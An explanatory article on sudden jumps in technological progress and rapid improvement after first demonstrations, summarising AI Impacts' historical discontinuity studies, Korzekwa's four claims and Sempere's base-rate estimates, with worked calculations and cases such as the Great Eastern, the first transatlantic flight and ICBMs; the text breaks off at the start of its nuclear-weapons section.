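# Sudden jumps in technological progress and rapid improvement after a first demonstration

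## What are a jump in progress and a first demonstration?

Most technologies improve gradually. Engines burn a little less fuel each decade, bridges span slightly longer distances, and each new record is close to what earlier records would predict. Occasionally a single development far exceeds that trend. Researchers call this a discontinuity, or a jump. A separate observation is that new inventions often work badly when first demonstrated and then improve fast. Much of the evidence on both comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases that AI Impacts, a small research group, compiled to inform expectations about artificial intelligence (AI).

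An invented example shows how a jump in progress can differ from a first demonstration. Suppose the world's best pump lifts 100 liters of water a minute, the best loom weaves 100 meters of cloth a day, and each record rises by 2 units a year. In year 11 an engineer builds a giant pump that lifts 322 liters. In the same year a loom built on a new principle sets the weaving record at 122 meters, exactly on the old trend. After that, the pump record again rises by 2 liters a year, while the loom record doubles every ten years.

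| Year | Best pump (liters a minute) | Best loom (meters a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 120 | 120 |
| 11 | 322 | 122 |
| 21 | 342 | 244 |
| 31 | 362 | 488 |
| 41 | 382 | 976 |

The pump's progress stands out in year 11. But both records began at 100, so the columns also show each technology's total progress, and the loom's total passes the pump's in year 27.

Real cases are messier but resemble both columns. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. About forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. Steam propulsion progressed more like the loom. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) reports that the first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, but that steam crossing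 speeds doubled in about 50 years, while sailing ships had taken roughly 300 years to double theirs.

### Metrics, trends and jumps

A metric is a quantity whose record someone tracks over time, such as bridge span or the speed of crossing the Atlantic. A single technology can be measured by many metrics. For machines that strip the seeds from cotton, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists metrics that include cotton processed per minute in a perfect laboratory, cotton per worker per day in actual use, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, and the number of injured workers. A new machine could transform one of these without changing the others, so the claim that a technology "jumped" means little unless the metric is named.

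The trend is the path future records would follow if they continued the pattern of past ones. Growth is linear when the metric gains the same amount each year, as the pump does before year 11 (100 + 2*t* liters after *t* years). It is exponential when the metric gains the same percentage each year. The natural measure of exponential growth is the doubling time, which is how long the metric takes to double. After year 11 the loom record is 122 × 2^(*t*/10) meters, with *t* now counted from that year, so it doubles every ten years and grows about 7% a year.

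A discontinuity is a single advance that goes far beyond what the past trend predicted. Its size is measured in years of progress at the past rate. The giant pump added 202 liters to the record, which would have taken 101 years at the past rate of 2 liters a year. It took one year, so this is a 100-year discontinuity. AI Impacts classifies discontinuities of 100 years or more as large and those of 10 to 100 years as moderate.

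The size of the jump depends on which trend is fitted to the past data. Growth from 100 to 120 liters over ten years fits a straight line, but it fits an exponential with a doubling time of 38 years nearly as well. Measured against the exponential, the same pump is only about 53 years ahead of its time, which is a moderate jump. AI Impacts' researchers therefore also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning that the past trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would reach the new point.

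A change of growth rate is a lasting shift in how fast a metric improves, whether or not its level also jumps. The loom's growth rate changes, but its record never jumps. In year 12 the record is about 131 meters, a gain worth a little over four years at the old pace, which is too small to count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) applies the same distinction to the idea that AI might speed up AI research. Each step in such a feedback loop would be only a little faster than the last, so strictly there would be no discontinuity, although a fast enough loop would look much like one to people living through it.

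A jump and a change in growth rate are hard to tell apart in historical data. Grace found a sharp change in growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends that the group studied, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She thought this suggested that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but said it was a quick observation that needed checking. Sparse records could produce part of the overlap. If the only surviving figures for the loom came from years 11 and 21, it would appear to have made 61 years of progress in ten years, a jump of 51 years, even though no jump occurred. A single surprising data point also cannot show whether progress has jumped or begun a faster pace, so AI Impacts' researchers generally waited for two in a row before treating the faster pace as the new trend.

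### First demonstrations

A first demonstration is the first time a device or method is shown to work at all, however badly. It may not appear in a table of records. For example, the new kind of loom might have first run in year 8, woven 15 meters in a day and jammed, when the weaving record was 116 meters.

On a narrow enough metric, every first demonstration is an infinitely large jump. When the first loom of a new kind is built, the number of such looms goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts excluded these jumps because every metric that begins at zero has one. Its researchers also argued that the exclusion leaves out little of importance, because an invention that matters should show up in some broader metric that people were already improving by other means. A new loom would show up in cloth produced per day, and a new kind of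 engine in the cost of moving a ton of freight. That seems right for most inventions, though the researchers acknowledged that they might have overlooked very broad metrics in unusual cases.

### Why a jump in capability need not be a jump in usefulness

A metric measures one attribute of a device, but potential users care about all of them. A builder can often set a record by giving up attributes that the metric leaves out. The Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War, fired shells to an altitude of about 25 miles, when the previous known record was around one mile. However, it carried a small payload, wore out its barrels, and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

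The size of a jump can depend heavily on how the metric is defined. Grace measured the speed of a 140-character message, and by that measure the first transatlantic telegraph cable, of 1858, was one of the largest jumps in the collection, since ships took over a week. But the cable needed 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

With this problem in mind, AI Impacts sorted its metrics into three types. Features are good qualities that are far from the whole purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship or the brightness of a lamp. Performance proxies, such as cotton processed per person per day, come close to measuring that purpose. Value proxies, such as the real price of books, also take costs into account. The researchers found more jumps per trend in features than in performance proxies. One plausible explanation is that features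 are easy to push to extremes because few people need extreme values, but Grace left for later work the question of whether jumps are more common in neglected metrics.

Usefulness can also rise without much of a jump in capability. When doctors began treating syphilis with penicillin, it was apparently not much more effective than its predecessor in patients who took the treatment. But it was far less unpleasant, so more patients took it. The group found no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths.

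There is usually a delay between the first demonstration and practical use, and its length can't be inferred from the size of a jump or the later growth rate. In *An Overview of Innovation*, Kline and Rosenberg attribute the delay to the need to satisfy technical, economic and other constraints all at once, which takes market judgment as well as engineering. The historians David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg say that introducing a new technology takes years, if not decades, according to *Paths of Innovation* (1999), American Scientist's review of their book on American technology in the 20th century. The loom that first ran in year 8 and held the record in year 11 might not have paid for itself in an ordinary mill until year 25, and any of those years could reasonably count as the date the technology arrived.

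### Where the inquiry came from

AI Impacts began publishing its cases in February 2015 to help answer whether AI performance is likely to jump on the way to human-level ability. The group reasoned that if a jump is likely, advanced AI is more likely to come sooner than predicted, surprise people and shift power abruptly. In that case, it argued, research should focus less on extrapolating current trends and more on preparation and warning signs. The group looked to past technologies for a base rate, which is how often to expect jumps before considering anything special about AI.

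In 2015, researchers at AI Impacts knew of only two examples of abrupt progress: nuclear weapons and the superconductors of the 1980s, which carry electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. *Introducing research bounties* (Grace, 2015) invited the public to send in more, and AI Impacts offered around $50 to $500 for each good one. Various people eventually made about ninety suggestions, and by 2020 the group had found ten events that produced a large, robust jump in at least one metric. Because the researchers had looked for discontinuous technologies, their collection is better evidence of what jumps look like than of how often an arbitrary technology makes one.

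### Korzekwa's four claims

Rick Korzekwa, one of the researchers on the project, noticed other patterns while working through these histories and described them in February 2022. He wrote about major advancements, such as flight, the transistor and penicillin, rather than discontinuities. He defined an advancement as a discrete event in which someone demonstrates a new capability or a device with a new principle of operation. The *Great Eastern* was a large discontinuity but not a major advancement in this sense, because it depended more on a willing builder than on any new method. The group found no discontinuity from penicillin, although it was a major advancement.

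Korzekwa claimed that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value. The first laser, for example, did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. He explained that people racing toward a milestone focus on the one attribute it requires and sacrifice the rest, as the crew of the first nonstop transatlantic flight did with a bomber modified for range. A crude version is also easier to build than a practical one, and building it teaches people much of what they need to make the practical one. The clearest exception he knew of was the atomic bomb, because secrecy, urgency and extremely scarce material led the Manhattan Project to solve many practical problems before it tested anything.

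After the first version, he continued, things improve very quickly. He meant that the doubling time itself gets shorter, as it does for the loom, not just that steady percentage growth continues from a new starting point. A first version lacks many improvements that are easy to find, and a device is easier to learn from once it is in use. His summary states the claim without qualification, but in the discussion that follows he says only that progress "often" speeds up. He also concedes that computer hardware is an obvious counterexample, since it kept to a remarkably smooth trend through several changes of underlying technology.

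The next claim is that lesser-known but notable advances usually come before the famous one, often after a long period of stagnation. For example, arc lamps and explosively driven flashes had already raised the intensity of artificial light before the laser appeared in 1960. In several cases, such earlier progress made the jump smaller than the group had expected or left no jump at all. Korzekwa found this pattern weaker than the previous one and suggested an explanation for it. Technological progress as a whole accelerated between 1700 and 2000, and every point on an accelerating curve comes after a stretch of unprecedented progress. If this fully explains the pattern, then the pattern is real but has little to do with major advances in particular.

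Lastly, he observed that experts tend to disagree about what will work until the demonstration. Scientists on the Manhattan Project gave widely different estimates of the bomb's power, and some expected it to fail. The researchers mostly agreed on the outline of the problem and knew which parts they did not understand, so Korzekwa distinguished their disagreement from plain confusion. Skeptics of penicillin, for instance, argued over its stability and its value as a treatment, but did not dispute that the mold produced an antibacterial substance.

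### How much weight the claims can bear

Korzekwa said he was presenting the claims rather than justifying them. He had looked for some counterexamples but had not done a serious statistical analysis, and he called his explanations largely speculative. He also acknowledged that most of his technologies had been collected as candidates for discontinuities, which favored dramatic events with clear metrics.

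He also put roughly 50% on at least one of the four claims being mostly wrong. If the claims were independent and equally likely to be right, each would have about an 84% chance of being mostly right. He guessed that new evidence would mostly lead him to narrow the class of technologies to which the claims apply. He offered them as a default against which to compare AI, and thought AI was unlikely to fit it.

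His list also includes only technologies that eventually succeeded, so it cannot show how often a poor first version leads nowhere. Another problem is that "first version" can be defined in different ways. The first steam engine could be Thomas Newcomen's of 1712, Thomas Savery's steam pump of 1698 or the spinning toy that Hero of Alexandria described in antiquity. The choice affects both how useless the first version was and how quickly progress followed.

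Korzekwa did not claim to be the first to see these patterns. He credited in particular *Patterns of Technological Innovation*, a 1981 book by Devendra Sahal, who studied how technologies evolve. An earlier report, *Who Learns What?* (Cantley and Sahal, 1980), illustrates that work with the history of the American farm tractor. By the 1940s, fuel efficiency, mechanical efficiency and power-to-weight ratio had almost stopped improving, because engineers had kept modifying essentially one design until it became too complicated to improve. Then farmers adopted the three-point hitch, which joins the tractor and its implements into a single machine. The hitch allowed a simpler overall design, and progress resumed.

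## How are jumps measured, and how common are they?

Korzekwa's claims describe how technologies have generally developed. The evidence on jumps is more numerical because AI Impacts applied the same calculation to each of its cases. The calculation is simple, but the choice of metric and trend can change a jump's measured size from several centuries of progress to about a decade.

### From a suggestion to a number of years

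The researchers first collected candidate jumps by offering bounties, asking on Facebook and Quora, talking to people they knew, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. When they wrote up the method, they had yet to start or finish work on about fifty of the suggestions.

For each candidate, the researchers chose one or more metrics based on what people would naturally care about and what data they could find. To check a claim that fishing hooks had suddenly become much stronger, for example, they might look up the strength of hooks, yearly spending on hooks, or the number of fish one hook could catch. They left out metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household discovered a cheap supplier.

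They then listed the best performance on record at each date. If a source gave a record as 10 to 12 units, they entered 10. If they knew only that an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, they dated it 2015.

The researchers then estimated the past rate of progress. They assumed a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly followed some other curve, and in ambiguous cases they leaned toward the exponential. They took the average rate between an earlier record and the latest one, rather than fitting a line through all the points. The earlier record did not have to be the first. For example, if a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, they might compare a new record in 1992 only with progress since 1967.

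With a past rate in hand, they could convert the new record into years. In AI Impacts' own example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and the metric had been rising by 2 units a year. A new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units represents 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. For a straight-line trend, the formula is:

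jump = (new record − last record) ÷ past yearly gain − years since the last record

Because the formula subtracts the elapsed years, it gives a jump of zero even when a metric stays flat for a century and then makes a century's worth of expected progress in one step.

Finally, a researcher judged whether each jump was robust. This step matters because the formula produces a number for almost any record. For example, Beauvais Cathedral became the tallest existing freestanding structure in 1569, by about two meters. Because the trend went back to prehistoric buildings, the average past gain was little more than a centimeter a year. AI Impacts therefore measured a jump of more than a century, but did not count it as robust.

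### The same example with an exponential trend

The 95-year answer assumes a linear trend. An exponential trend depends on the ratio between records, so the calculation also requires the metric's starting level and how long it had been growing. Suppose it had risen from 400 to 600 units over a century, still an average of 2 units a year. The exponential growth rate is then ln(600/400) ÷ 100, or about 0.41% a year. At that rate, going from 600 to 800 takes ln(800/600) ÷ 0.0041, or about 71 years, and subtracting the five elapsed years leaves a jump of 66 years. If the metric had instead risen from 200 to 600 units over two centuries, the average gain would again be 2 units a year, but the jump would be 47 years.

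When a metric rises over time, an exponential trend always gives a smaller jump than a straight line between the same two points, because the exponential is climbing faster by the end of the period. According to Grace, explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power over roughly a thousand years, and early nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500 times its power. That jump equals about three million years of progress on a straight line, but about 7,000 years on an exponential, which is the figure the group gives. The jump is huge either way, so the choice of curve hardly matters here.

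The choice of trend line matters more for the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic. The fastest liners went from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, and the flight averaged 106 knots in 1919. AI Impacts assumes a straight-line trend, which puts the flight 351 years ahead of it. An exponential trend through the same two ship records puts the flight about 101 years ahead, which barely counts as a large jump.

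When a metric falls over time, a jump can be larger measured against an exponential trend than against a linear one. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere studied record times for traveling around the world. By 1870, liners and trains had cut the record by 525 days. He measured this as a 740-year jump on a linear trend, which counts every day saved equally, and a 1,986-year jump on an exponential trend, which counts every halving of the time equally. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the linear trend and 27.5 years ahead of the exponential one. Sempere thought the linear trend fitted poorly and pointed out that it would eventually predict negative travel times.

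### What the collection contains

By April 2020 AI Impacts had examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained at least one large jump. In all, 63 separate events produced 88 jumps, 39 of them large. The researchers judged only 20 of the 88 to be robust. Fourteen of those 20 were also large, and they came from the following ten events.

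| Event | Year | Metric | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
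| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

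Ten events account for fourteen jumps because one event can set records in several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser counts three times, since the group tracked the tallest structure ever built, the tallest freestanding structure ever built and the tallest freestanding structure standing at the time. The *Great Eastern* counts twice, for cargo capacity and for weight, and the transatlantic flight counts twice, for passengers and for military payloads.

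Grace gives the number of trends as 37 at the start of her post and 38 in the summary. The main results page also gives 38, but when she sorts the trends by the shape of their curves, the groups add up to 37. Most likely, either the lower number is an earlier count or the sorting omits one trend. With either total, the 12 trends that contained a large robust jump make up 32%.

Large robust jumps made up about 1.4% of new data points in the average trend, but about 14% of its total progress. In trends with at least one such jump, they accounted for 38% of progress. The average trend had about one of these jumps per thousand years, though that figure depends heavily on how many slow early centuries the data include.

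These results led Grace to think that jumps of more than about ten years were more common than she had believed, though still not very common. AI Impacts had called them rare, with around five verified examples, in its earlier discussion of advanced AI. Grace had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that few existed, but the group later received better suggestions and found jumps where it was not particularly looking for them. The more systematic calculation also picked up many jumps that nobody would notice on a graph, and she was less sure how much those mattered.

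### Where the jumps cluster

Jumps were far more common in features of usable products than in other metrics. AI Impacts further sorted its features and proxies by whether they described usable products or basic physical quantities, such as the energy of a particle accelerator. The 16 product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 metrics averaged 0.7.

| Type of metric | Trends | Jumps per trend | Large jumps per trend |
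|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All other types | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The high average for product features depends on five subjects, which account for all 73 of the jumps in features: ship size, the height of structures, bridge spans, altitude, and speed across the Atlantic. Ship size and the height of structures account for 46 of the 88 jumps in the whole collection, and several of those trends largely repeat one another. Grace also suggested that features might be easier to measure, which would make their jumps easier to find. Only three metrics were meant to capture overall value. None of them jumped, and their data were particularly poor.

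Jumps were also more common in trends without a consistent shape. All ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others contained jumps, while the 20 trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to contain one. Some of this difference probably comes from the method, since an irregular trend is harder to extrapolate and a jump can itself make a trend irregular.

Most of the jumps happened after 1800. That could reflect faster progress, but records are much better for the last two centuries, and the group did not report jumps where it lacked the data to measure them. Within that period, Grace saw no obvious increase in how often jumps happened. Seven of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps happened by 1960.

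Measuring jumps in years may miss some recent ones. When a metric doubles every few months, even a very large advance is only a few years ahead of trend. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a later post by Sempere, imagined a trillion-dollar AI project appearing when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate computing for AI was then growing, this ten-thousandfold leap would be slightly less than four years ahead of trend, too little to count as even a moderate jump.

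### Jumps that depend on the curve

The most serious technical doubt is about warship size. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) covers the Royal Navy's largest line-of-battle ships from 1637 to 1876. Their cargo capacity jumped ahead of its trend eleven times, each time by 10 to 100 years of progress, when the trend is modeled as a straight line followed by an exponential.

But the researchers noticed that another curve fitted better. When they plotted one divided by the cube of the tonnage, the points fell along a roughly straight line, which corresponds to the formula:

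tonnage = (1 ÷ (*c* × year + *d*))^(1/3)

Here *c* and *d* are constants chosen to fit the data. This curve is a type of hyperbola, whose doubling time keeps shrinking, whereas an exponential's stays constant. The curve reaches infinity at a definite date, in this case about 1869. None of the navy's ships was more than ten years ahead of this trend. The lead of HMS *Warrior*, an armored iron ship of 1860, fell from 77 years to nine. The lead of the *Great Eastern*, which was not a naval ship, fell from 416 years to 11.

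The ships' weights show the same pattern. Grace counted eight jumps in weight that disappear with a hyperbola, so the choice of curve decides whether 19 of the collection's 88 jumps exist at all. (The ship-size page lists only six in weight, a reminder that the data contain small inconsistencies.)

The hyperbola predicts an infinitely large ship in 1869, so it rules out large jumps close to that date. Eleven years before it, for example, no ship can be more than 11 years early. The hyperbola also turned out to be wrong, since infinitely large ships did not arrive, and the group had no explanation for why ship size should follow one. The earlier warships are a better test of which curve to believe. *Ville de Paris* was 31 years ahead of the usual trend in 1795 and *Queen* was 41 years ahead in 1839, but neither seems to have used dramatically new technology. When a long series of records keeps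 beating the forecast, the forecast was probably too low, so the naval jumps mostly seem to result from the choice of curve. The *Great Eastern* looks like a real exception to its trend, because no ship exceeded it for about forty years.

The researchers had no long data series for the world's largest ships, so they compared the *Great Eastern* with the trend in the navy's largest ships. They argued that the overall trend could not have been much steeper than the naval one, because the world record could never be lower than the naval record and was only slightly higher three years before the *Great Eastern*.

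Sempere judged the same ship by length and called it a jump of about 40 years, a tenth of AI Impacts' figure. He counted the years until a longer ship appeared, in 1899, while AI Impacts estimated how long the earlier trend would have taken to reach the *Great Eastern*. Length also makes the ship look less extreme than weight does. The *Great Eastern* was not quite twice as long as the ships before it, but a ship 1.8 times as large in every dimension has nearly six times the volume.

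The choice of period can matter as much as the choice of curve. The Eiffel Tower was roughly 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, because builders had barely improved on the pyramids for millennia. It was only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure then standing, which the researchers measured from 1874, when records had begun to rise again. Shorter periods had the opposite effect for land speed records, where AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years relative to the whole history, but found four when it divided that history into separate straight-line trends.

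*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes the same ambiguity in the world economy. Economic output over ten thousand years fits a single hyperbola, so its growth could be called continuous, but the Industrial Revolution still looks like an explosion on a scale of millennia.

### Selection and missing data

Because the researchers favored jumps in choosing both technologies and metrics, AI Impacts calls its frequencies a loose upper bound for similar trends.

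"Loose" matters because some errors go the other way. The group examined many trends for only part of their history, so it could have missed jumps outside that period. The result also depends on whether one counts trends or subject areas. Large robust jumps appear in 32% of the trends but in 9 of the 21 subject areas (43%), because a broad area has more places for a jump to occur.

Missing records can also create apparent jumps. In cotton ginning, machines of 1747 and 1788 each appear more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but the researchers suspected they had missed earlier machines. Their figures for book production come at intervals of 50 or 100 years, so a point a century ahead of the curve is at most two intervals early. Grace judged this not very surprising in a noisy series.

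She expected further work to change many details but not the broad picture. She would not be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost one or two events, but a change of more than three would surprise her. Her confidence is about the trends the group examined, not how the group chose them.

### Sempere's broader list

Sempere had noticed the selection problem in his first study, where people had told him about the *Great Eastern* because it was surprising. He suggested that working through a general list of fields would be a better way to find a base rate. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he did something similar with 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read enough about each technology to judge whether its progress had been discontinuous.

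He concluded that 19 of them had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps "big," which is 24% of the list. He then assumed that about a third of the big ones would still look large and robust after a more thorough investigation. That gives 4 out of 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%.

For each technology with a big jump, except printing, he also counted the years to the jump from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. The average was 88 years, which suggests that a technology that will eventually jump has about a 1% chance of doing so each year. He warned that this chance might not be constant over a technology's life.

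The estimate avoids AI Impacts' main selection problem but has other weaknesses. Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia entries and his own judgment rather than measured trends, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him too ready to see them. The list favors technologies that became important enough to appear in a history, and the step from 24% to 8% is an assumption.

A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the two projects had measured different stages of a selection process. AI Impacts had started with technologies that someone thought might have jumped, kept the promising ones, gathered data and looked for large, robust jumps. Its 32% was the share of promising cases in which it found such jumps. Sempere had estimated the share of all technologies that would look promising. This implies that multiplying the two rates would give a better estimate of the overall frequency, and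 24% times 32% is about 8%, close to Sempere's own figure.

The team member also noted that AI Impacts had investigated eight of the technologies on Sempere's list. Sempere considered seven of them big jumps, while AI Impacts had found jumps in three, all of them large and robust. Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to rule out a true rate of 32%, which would produce two jumps 28% of the time and three jumps 27% of the time.

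The team member's other concern was that Sempere's list mixed broad fields, such as robotics, with narrow products, such as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it could easily have a jump somewhere. Sempere checked his data and found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow categories, though medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad ones (29% against 10%). This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because Sempere also decided which categories counted as broad.

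### Does the measurement miss what matters?

One commenter on Sempere's post objected to the idea of continuity itself, arguing that researchers who search enough archives and examine enough variables can make almost any development look continuous. Coronavirus cases rose along a smooth curve, but that was little help to people who did not see the epidemic coming. The commenter proposed asking instead whether a development was discontinuous for other large groups and the way they made decisions. For example, progress in large ships might look steady on a graph but still have shocked the Aztecs.

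Sempere replied that he had not looked for reasons to dismiss jumps. For example, he counted radar as a jump because it progressed so fast, even though it improved over several versions during the Second World War. Radar also affected German decisions, since Germany's submarine fleet became much less effective once the Allies deployed it. He added that if he had wrongly dismissed some jumps, 24% would be a lower bound.

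This is a good answer to the charge of undercounting, but it does not settle the commenter's main point, which is about consequences. AI Impacts' calculation compares a record with earlier records, so it would produce the same result whether the advance changed the world or, like the Paris Gun, had little military value. A smooth trend is useful to people who are watching the right metric and understand what it implies, but everyone else may still be surprised.

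A commenter on Korzekwa's post similarly complained that researchers could choose the metric and the period to fit a story. The Eiffel Tower and Royal Navy examples show that this risk is real, and it applies equally to people who want to find jumps and people who want to explain them away.

### What a random sample would add

Grace listed a more random sample of trends as future work. Such a sample would give an estimate instead of an upper bound. To be useful, it would need a defined population of metrics, and researchers would have to choose the metrics, the periods and the rule for fitting curves before looking at the data. They could also sample features and measures of performance separately, to see whether the gap between 4.6 and 0.7 jumps per trend remains.

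The sample would have to be fairly large. Even if AI Impacts had picked its 38 trends at random, finding large robust jumps in 12 of them would give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 48% for the true rate. Sempere's estimate of 4 in 50 would have an interval of about 3% to 19%, before allowing for errors of judgment. If the true rate is around 10%, measuring it to within three percentage points would take nearly 400 independent trends. Good historical data are hard to find, and the trends that people recorded are unlikely to be typical.

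Grace also suggested studying the size of every step in a trend, rather than only the jumps. If ordinary improvements follow a recognizable distribution, researchers could use the many small steps to estimate how often very large ones should occur.

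## Why do some technologies suddenly exceed the past trend?

A base rate treats all jumps alike, but jumps have different causes, and some of those causes are visible years in advance.

Some jumps have little to do with technology. In 1493 Columbus crossed the Atlantic so much faster than he had the year before that his second voyage counts as a 1,465-year jump in crossing speed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) attributes this to chance differences between voyages, a more experienced crew, and the fact that on the second voyage Columbus was aiming for the place he reached. The series of records began with a slow crossing. The large jumps of the 19th and 20th centuries need other explanations.

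### Aircraft and the width of the Atlantic

Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. The Wright brothers' airplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour (26 knots), roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Grace points out that if the plane could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships. But early planes flew a few hundred feet, and a nonstop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Aircraft became much faster between 1903 and 1919, but none of that progress affected the Atlantic record.

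A few weeks before the first nonstop transatlantic flight, a crew flew across in stages, but the trip took more than ten days. Steamships had needed only about six days since the 1870s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first nonstop flight, flying a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours at an average of 106 knots.

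A simple model describes what happened. Let S(*t*) be the record speed of the old technology in year *t*, N(*t*) the speed of the new technology, R(*t*) its range, and D the distance it has to cover. The new technology can't compete until R reaches D. If that happens in year T, and the old record has been rising by *s* a year, then:

jump = (N(T) − S(T)) ÷ *s*

Here S(T) is the speed that the old trend predicts for year T. If the last actual record is older than that, the calculation uses the old record and subtracts the years since, as AI Impacts does. The last liner record was 26 knots in 1909, so for the 1919 flight:

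351 = (106 − 26) ÷ *s* − 10

Solving this gives *s* = 80 ÷ 361, or about 0.22 knots a year. The liners' speed records rose at about the same rate, from 11 to 26 knots over 68 years. At that rate, a gain of 80 knots would take about 360 years, but it happened suddenly.

In the model, the jump also grew while aircraft lacked the range to cross the Atlantic. Between the Wright brothers' plane and the Atlantic flight, aircraft speed rose from 26 to 106 knots, or 5 knots a year. This was about 23 times the rate of improvement for liners, so each year of waiting added about 22 years to the eventual jump. If planes had been able to cross in 1907, the jump would have been only about 93 years. The calculation is rough because it compares the first plane's top speed with the bomber's average speed over an ocean, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. By the same reasoning, aircraft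 should have made a smaller jump on a shorter route, such as the English Channel, which Louis Blériot flew across in 1909.

If the range requirement caused the jump, aircraft speed itself should have risen smoothly, and it did. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* lists no jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1956. The Atlantic record also became smoother once aircraft held it, because later planes were measured against a trend set by other planes. Concorde crossed at 1,035 knots in 1973, nearly ten times as fast as Alcock and Brown, but it was only 19 years ahead of the trend.

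AI Impacts' researchers saw the 1919 flight as support for the idea that jumps come from fundamental changes in technology. Jet-propelled cars suggest that such a change is not enough. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* shows the record rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year shortly before the first jet-propelled vehicle and by 164 miles an hour each year afterward, but none of the new records was a large jump. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, noted that the first jet cars to beat piston-engine cars were only slightly faster. She guessed that people introduce a new technology as soon as it works at all, rather than waiting until it works well. Unlike a transatlantic plane, a jet car did not have to cross an ocean before its speed counted, so it took the record soon after jet cars became faster than piston-engine cars. In the model, N then equals S, so the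 jump is zero and only the growth rate changes.

### Missiles that had to be fast

An airplane's range and speed are separate properties, so a slow plane with enough fuel could have been the first to cross the Atlantic. A ballistic missile's range, however, depends on its speed when its engines stop, because they burn only during the first part of the flight and the missile coasts the rest of the way.

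Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at speed *v* and at an angle of 45 degrees, which gives the longest range, travels a distance of:

D = *v*² ÷ *g*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. The shortest Atlantic crossing is about 2,600 kilometers, which requires a launch speed *v* of about 5 kilometers per second. Some of that speed carries the missile upward, and the forward part is *v* ÷ √2, or about 7,000 knots.

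In August 1957, the Soviet R-7 became the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) to fly successfully. Grace roughly estimates that ICBMs cut the minimum time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the R-7's speed at about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the past rate.

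The researchers were unsure of the missile's speed and thought it might have been as low as 5,000 knots. But they calculated that the jump would be less than a century only if the missile flew at under 2,314 knots, and a projectile that slow would land within 300 kilometers. Their figures imply that the earlier record had been rising by about 19 knots a year, so even at the minimum of 7,000 knots, the jump would have been about 340 years.

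In the model, the missile's speed at the time of the jump depends on the distance D, not on how long engineers take to reach it. If the first ICBM had come ten years later, aircraft would have had ten more years to improve and the jump would have been ten years smaller. For the Atlantic flight, a ten-year delay would have made the jump more than 200 years larger.

Grace adds that a large jump had to come, given that rockets were improving faster than aircraft and the range they needed implied a speed far above the existing record. Physics alone did not make a jump inevitable. There would have been none if aircraft had reached missile speeds first, or if rockets had improved slowly enough for aircraft to keep up.

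### Nuclear weapons

Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms. Nuclear fission releases it by splitting the nucleus of an atom, where far stronger forces are at work. Grace compared how much energy various materials store per kilogram:

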